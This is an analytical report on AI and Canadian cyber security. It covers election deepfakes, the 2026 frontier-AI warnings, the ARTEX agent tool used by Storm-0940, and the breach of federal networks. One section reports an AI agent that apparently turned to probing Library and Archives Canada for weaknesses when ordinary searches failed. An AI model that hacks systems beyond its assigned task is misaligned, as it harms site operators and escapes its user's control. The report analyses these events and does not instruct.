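After the general election, SITE monitored an August 2025 by-election in Alberta. It expected minimal foreign interference and saw none, according to the SITE Task Force's *Threats to the Battle River—Crowfoot by election* (2025). But CSE expects the threat to future general elections to grow, and the Observatory expects more convincing deepfakes, because tools that generate video with matching voices came out just after the 2025 general election.

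### Whether the warnings do harm

Public warnings about AI may lower trust in elections. If people constantly hear that anything could be fake, they may stop believing what is real, and a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. CSE acknowledged part of the problem in 2023, writing that public awareness of deepfakes can cast doubt on legitimate sources.

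Some evidence for this comes from the United States. ISD, which researches disinformation, examined social media users' claims about whether election content was authentic and found them wrong 52% of the time. Users mistook real material for AI-generated material more often than they made the opposite mistake. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no measurable effect of AI on the US election result, but Intersec (2025) reported fears that AI threats and the hype around them were eroding trust.

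In January 2025, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who led the public inquiry into foreign interference, called information manipulation an existential threat to democracy. Her 860-page final report did not explain exactly why disinformation was the greatest danger, according to Q107's *Why Hogue thinks disinformation is democracy’s greatest threat*. In the Observatory's survey, 84% of Canadians were at least moderately concerned about misleading AI content before the election, and 81% still were afterwards, even though it had done little harm.

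The case for warning people is that they can't guard against something they have never heard of, and that silence looks like concealment if the facts come out later. Hogue recommended that the government communicate more proactively. Aengus Bridgman, the Observatory's director, told CHCH during the campaign that there was a great deal of AI content but no evidence yet that it was manipulating Canadians. He attributed this to voters' greater awareness of deepfakes and foreign interference. That is plausible, but the fakes may also have been unconvincing or reached few people.

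Trust in Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, rose from 89% to 94% among Liberals over the campaign and fell from 64% to 61% among Conservatives, who also saw more online claims of election fraud. These surveys can't isolate the effect of official warnings. A better test would be to show CSE's forecast to some randomly chosen voters and not to others, then ask both groups to judge a mix of real and fake material.

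During the campaign, the panel tried to avoid giving the attackers' operations a larger audience. Officials gave five weekly briefings to the media. They named the WeChat account because its posts had a large audience, but described Russian tactics only in general terms because few people had seen the websites. They also held back the details of the operation against Tay at first, partly to protect his privacy, and made them public on 21 April, a week before the vote. Voters can learn about an operation late under this approach, but it is better than a general alarm. People know what to distrust when they are warned about a particular account, whereas a warning that attackers are "very likely to use AI" could apply to anything they see.

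### Advice to voters and campaigns

In a statement quoted by Global News, Xavier advised Canadians to think critically about what they see online. She added that CSE was ready to run foreign cyber operations to defend the country if needed. SITE advised Canadians to check information before sharing it, be wary of sensational posts, rely on reputable sources and report anything suspicious.

Checking the source is more useful than studying a picture for flaws. CSE judged in 2023 that people could very likely make deepfakes faster than anyone could detect them. Even the specialised detector used on the 2025 election images missed more than a fifth of the fakes in its test. A voter who sees a video of a party leader promoting an investment should look for the story on the broadcaster's website.

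The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that election bodies and other democratic institutions prepare a standard reply or a page of common questions about synthetic content. It also advises them to use multi-factor authentication on networks that host electoral processes, have a plan for handling incidents, and report fraud to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. A prepared reply is particularly useful to a campaign, which may have only hours to respond to a fake released just before election day.

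The Cyber Centre advises the major parties and has guides for candidates and campaign teams. In April 2025 the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, emailed security advice and reporting instructions to every confirmed candidate. It had not done this in a general election before. Elections Canada gets more direct help, because the Cyber Centre's sensors and CSE's defensive cyber operations also cover its systems.

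## The 2026 warnings about AI-run attacks and the intrusions into federal networks

In June 2026 the Cyber Centre warned that the newest AI models would soon make attacks much faster. By November it was reporting months of activity against Canadian organisations from servers running AI-enabled attack tools, and the federal government was dealing with intruders on its own networks.

### The June warnings

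The warnings began with *Frontier artificial intelligence*, a guidance document from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Its main example is Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The Cyber Centre wrote that Mythos had shown unprecedented ability to find software flaws by itself, write code that exploits flaws nobody has fixed yet, and carry out attacks in several stages.

The Cyber Centre told organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks could get past their preventive controls and move faster than software companies can publish fixes. It said operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, might have to work for long periods without any outside connection. But it noted that in British tests, AI did much worse at attacking a complex industrial control system, although the newest models were the first to make consistent progress.

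On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, Gupta among them, addressed a joint statement to boards and executives. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." That sentence includes no probability and no event that anyone could check. Forecasting that models will beat expectations is also odd, because anyone who believes it should raise their expectations. The practical advice was clearer: expose fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. The signatories acknowledged that none of this was new.

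Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued a statement in which Gupta urged every organisation in Canada to act that day. He called good cyber hygiene (routine precautions such as prompt updates and strong authentication) organisations' "most powerful and effective advantage".

In the same statement, the Cyber Centre revealed that it takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. It did not explain its role or say whether its staff had used the model on Canadian systems. By taking part, it should learn what new models can do sooner than it would from watching attackers, but some of its knowledge of frontier AI may come from a company that sells the technology.

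### Industrial systems and old divorce records

In September the Cyber Centre warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems connected to the internet. These systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The campaign affected energy, water, chemical, food and manufacturing facilities, among others. The campaign is consistent with the British tests, since finding a poorly protected control system online is much easier than working through a complex industrial network.

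The other September case probably had no human attacker. Transluce, a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity, reported that an AI agent had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), the agent sent 899 queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried code that probed for weaknesses. Transluce saw similarities with other incidents involving OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to them.

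Century-old divorce records would be of little obvious use to a spy. More likely, somebody asked an AI agent to do historical research, and the agent tried hacking when ordinary searches failed. If so, this is a case of an agent exceeding its instructions.

Transluce reported the activity to the government on 28 September. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems "at this time" and that public websites routinely receive malicious requests. Transluce also thought the attempt had failed, so the reassurance was probably right, but officials were still assessing the report when they gave it. They did not disclose whether the Cyber Centre's own sensors had detected the requests almost four months earlier.

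### ARTEX and Storm-0940

By October the Cyber Centre had a much more serious example in ARTEX, an offensive security tool (software made to test defences by attacking them). ARTEX coordinates a team of AI agents that can carry out most stages of a break-in with little human help. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it publicly earlier in 2026 and said it was for research and authorised testing when withdrawing the code on 8 October, after attackers misused it. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times.

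*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) describes the campaign that prompted the Cyber Centre's warning. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government. The group used ARTEX AI agents against hundreds of organisations worldwide. Most attempts failed, but the group got into many organisations, and in some cases it went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. Microsoft based its attribution partly on matches between internet addresses from one of the attacks and addresses in its own investigations. Before Microsoft published its findings, China's foreign ministry had denied any knowledge of earlier incidents involving ARTEX.

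In its October bulletin, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that the reusable tool mattered more than the group behind this campaign. People still chose the targets, set the objectives and supervised, but they could hand more of the remaining work to machines. The Centre judged that AI-enabled activity will "likely" become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves, but gave no date.

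The bulletin's figure of under three hours describes some of the successful attacks in one campaign. The typical time could be much longer, and a defender who plans for three hours is planning for close to the worst case Microsoft reported.

The November advisory describes servers running ARTEX that had been targeting Canadian organisations in several sectors for months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had not attributed this activity to anyone, and it noted that a targeted organisation has not necessarily been breached.

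China may have been attacking Canada with ARTEX, as the two documents together could suggest, but the tool is poor evidence of China's involvement. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including two that the company labels as North Korean, and anyone with one of the 12,000 copies could also be using it. The Cyber Centre judges that China is almost certainly the greatest cyberespionage threat to Canada, but it did not link that judgement to the ARTEX activity.

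The advisory also breaks down the infrastructure, such as servers, that the Cyber Centre had identified worldwide as associated with AI-enabled offensive tools. About 46% of it was associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. These figures are not specific to Canada and don't measure the share of cyber attacks that involve AI.

The figure also doesn't measure ARTEX's share of AI-enabled attacks. If 46 ARTEX servers each probed one company while a single server running another tool probed a thousand, ARTEX would account for most of the servers but very few of the attacks. Some of the servers may also belong to legitimate security testers, and analysts can count only what they recognise, which favours tools that are easy to spot.

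### The breach of the export control system

On 25 November Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, discovered a breach of its online system for issuing export permits. It shut the system down and restored it three days later, according to ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). On 30 November the government disclosed that the breach was part of a wider pattern of unauthorised activity it had detected on its networks over several weeks. It warned that it might take public websites offline while it installed security patches.

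The next day the government said about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents were affected, an average of about 27 documents for each person or organisation. Export applications could be useful to a foreign government or a competitor because they can show which companies sell sensitive goods, and to whom. It is unclear from the word "affected" whether the intruders copied the documents or only had access to them.

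The Cyber Centre said on 3 December that no other information was compromised, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). Officials had taken the Canadian Armed Forces' recruitment portal offline because of suspicious activity, but the portal had lost no data.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote only that the intruders appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, without naming one or explaining what the AI had done. Its officials added that attackers often rely on well-known techniques and flaws, and that AI helps them find and use these faster, but this was a general remark and may not describe how the intruders got into the export system.

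In early December, outsiders still did not know whether the intruders had used ARTEX, how long they had been inside before 25 November, or whether they could have done the same thing without AI. Defence Minister David McGuinty had no details to give about who was responsible. Britain's welfare and pensions department and the European Commission had also suffered AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but Canada did not link its own case to either.

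The Cyber Centre published its November advisory only about ten days before 30 November, so the "several weeks" before that date probably began before the advisory came out. The Cyber Centre may therefore have been warning other organisations about a threat it was already finding on federal networks.

### Jones's response

Scott Jones had been chief for six weeks when he told a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa on 2 December that "we are not doomed," The Canadian Press reported. He compared digital disruptions to a traffic jam caused by a highway accident, which people have to get used to and have no reason to panic about.

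Jones accepted that AI makes attacks easier, but argued that it makes defence easier too: "Software today is more secure than it was yesterday." There is good reason to believe this, because a software company can check its own code before release with the same kind of model an attacker would use. Each flaw it fixes protects every customer who installs the new version.

The difficulty is the delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix on every machine. Otto (2026) interviewed three prominent security specialists for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, and they said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Jones could be right about new software, but organisations with old software, including governments, which run a lot of it, could still become less safe because an attacker can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with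 the previous version.

Jones's advice on recovery applies whoever wins that race. He said leaders need recovery plans and should rehearse them under stress, including what to do if email or the phones stop working. Reevely reports that Jones told them not to leave this to the IT department, because a breach interrupts services and can become an economic problem. Jones pointed out that systems also fail without an attacker, as when botched upgrades cut off Microsoft customers and grounded flights in the United States.

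Those upgrades illustrate a risk in the Cyber Centre's advice for keeping up with AI-driven attacks, which is to install patches more often and spend less time testing them first. The advice is probably right for a system exposed to the internet, but it makes accidental outages of the kind Jones described more likely.

### Whether basic security is still enough

The Cyber Centre maintained throughout that AI makes ordinary precautions more important and that the fundamentals "remain effective". Storm-0940's attacks are decent evidence for this, because the group relied on familiar methods such as trying passwords in bulk. Its attack through ConnectWise, an IT management company, involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but nearly 98% of the activity consisted of accounts locking the attacker out after repeated failures, which is a very basic precaution. Geller (2026), in *Don’t let AI distract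 from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, reported that American officials and executives made the same case in September and thought simple attacks were still far more consequential than anything AI was doing.

But an attacker who can automate attempts with little effort doesn't need most of them to succeed. If 95% of 400 targets resist, the attacker still has 20 victims. The ConnectWise attackers also had stolen credentials for a backup service that customers had already allowed into their systems, so a customer's own strong passwords would not have kept them out. Reviewing what outside suppliers can reach would have limited the damage. The Cyber Centre recommends this, though fewer organisations would think of it as basic.

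Speed is the bigger problem. A company that installs patches once a month and calls a meeting before disconnecting a server, which used to be sensible practice, would be too slow to stop an intruder who needs three hours. The October bulletin therefore tells organisations to decide in advance who may isolate an account or a network, and to practise for incidents that unfold within hours. Patching can't help against flaws that have no patch yet, and the Cyber Centre expects AI to find more of them.

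For critical infrastructure, the Cyber Centre says that prevention is not enough. Through its Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation (CIREN) initiative, it wants owners and operators to prepare for losing important systems, suppliers or communications, or no longer being able to trust them. A water utility, for example, might need to run its pumps by hand with its internet connection cut. So the claim about fundamentals holds if they include containment and recovery and people can carry them out quickly.

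In an audit tabled in October 2025, the Auditor General found that the federal government had the tools to defend its networks but also had serious gaps. Her deputy, Andrew Hayes, summarised the gaps at a January 2026 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (*Evidence*, 2026). Treasury Board policy required only 42% of federal organisations to use the central cyber defence services of CSE and Shared Services Canada, though others had opted in. Those two bodies had no complete inventory of government devices. They and the Treasury Board Secretariat also coordinated too slowly during attacks. In a major attack about two years earlier, the delay gave the intruder more time with public servants' personal information.

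Faster attacks make each of these gaps more serious. Nobody can patch a server within hours if they don't know it exists, and three organisations that need days to agree on a response will act too late.

Jones, who then ran Shared Services Canada, replied that the audit had also found the government's cyber security plan sound and comprehensive. Shared Services was extending its network and security services to 43 small departments and agencies and was due to finish by the end of March 2027. After delays, it had also begun installing software that automatically identifies devices on the network, with more than 36,000 installations since July 2025. He added that Shared Services blocks about 6.5 trillion threats a year. That figure is a poor measure of security, because a single request that gets through can do more harm than a trillion blocked ones.

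Xavier, then still chief of CSE, told the committee that most federal institutions used at least one of its sensors, but the auditors wanted sensors on every device. She and Jones accepted the findings. The work they described was sensible, but part of it was not due to finish until four months after the November intrusions. No public evidence connects the gaps the audit found to the breach at Global Affairs, and the quick restoration of the export system suggests that some of the recovery planning worked.

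### The critics and the government's reply

Some criticism came before the breach. In early October, the technology news site BetaKit ran a column, *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?* (2026), which argued that the government had said a lot about adopting AI and much less about making it safe. The column dismissed Carney's proposed technology stability board as theoretical and noted that new federal guidelines for data centres were voluntary. It also asked what would happen if the next attack, perhaps on the tax agency or the defence department, succeeded.

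Eight weeks later, an attack on a different department succeeded. Stricter Canadian rules for AI companies would probably not have stopped it if the intruders used a tool like ARTEX, which anyone could copy and connect to a model of their choice. Rules for developers could help more in a case like Library and Archives, where the company that runs an agent can control what it does. The auditors' criticisms are more relevant to the November breach.

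Carney replied on 3 December that Canada has "very strong cyberdefences" and that the cyber threat had changed dramatically in the previous six months. That is a fair description of the technology, but the Five Eyes agencies had given their warning in June, at the start of that period, and the audit was even older. By the time the government disclosed the intrusions, it had already issued departments a direction on preparing their cyber security for frontier AI. There was no public information on how far departments had followed it.

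Carney also said that Canada could use its offensive cyber capabilities "if appropriate". CSE would first have to identify a target and confirm that it was outside Canada. As of early December, the government had not publicly identified the attackers.
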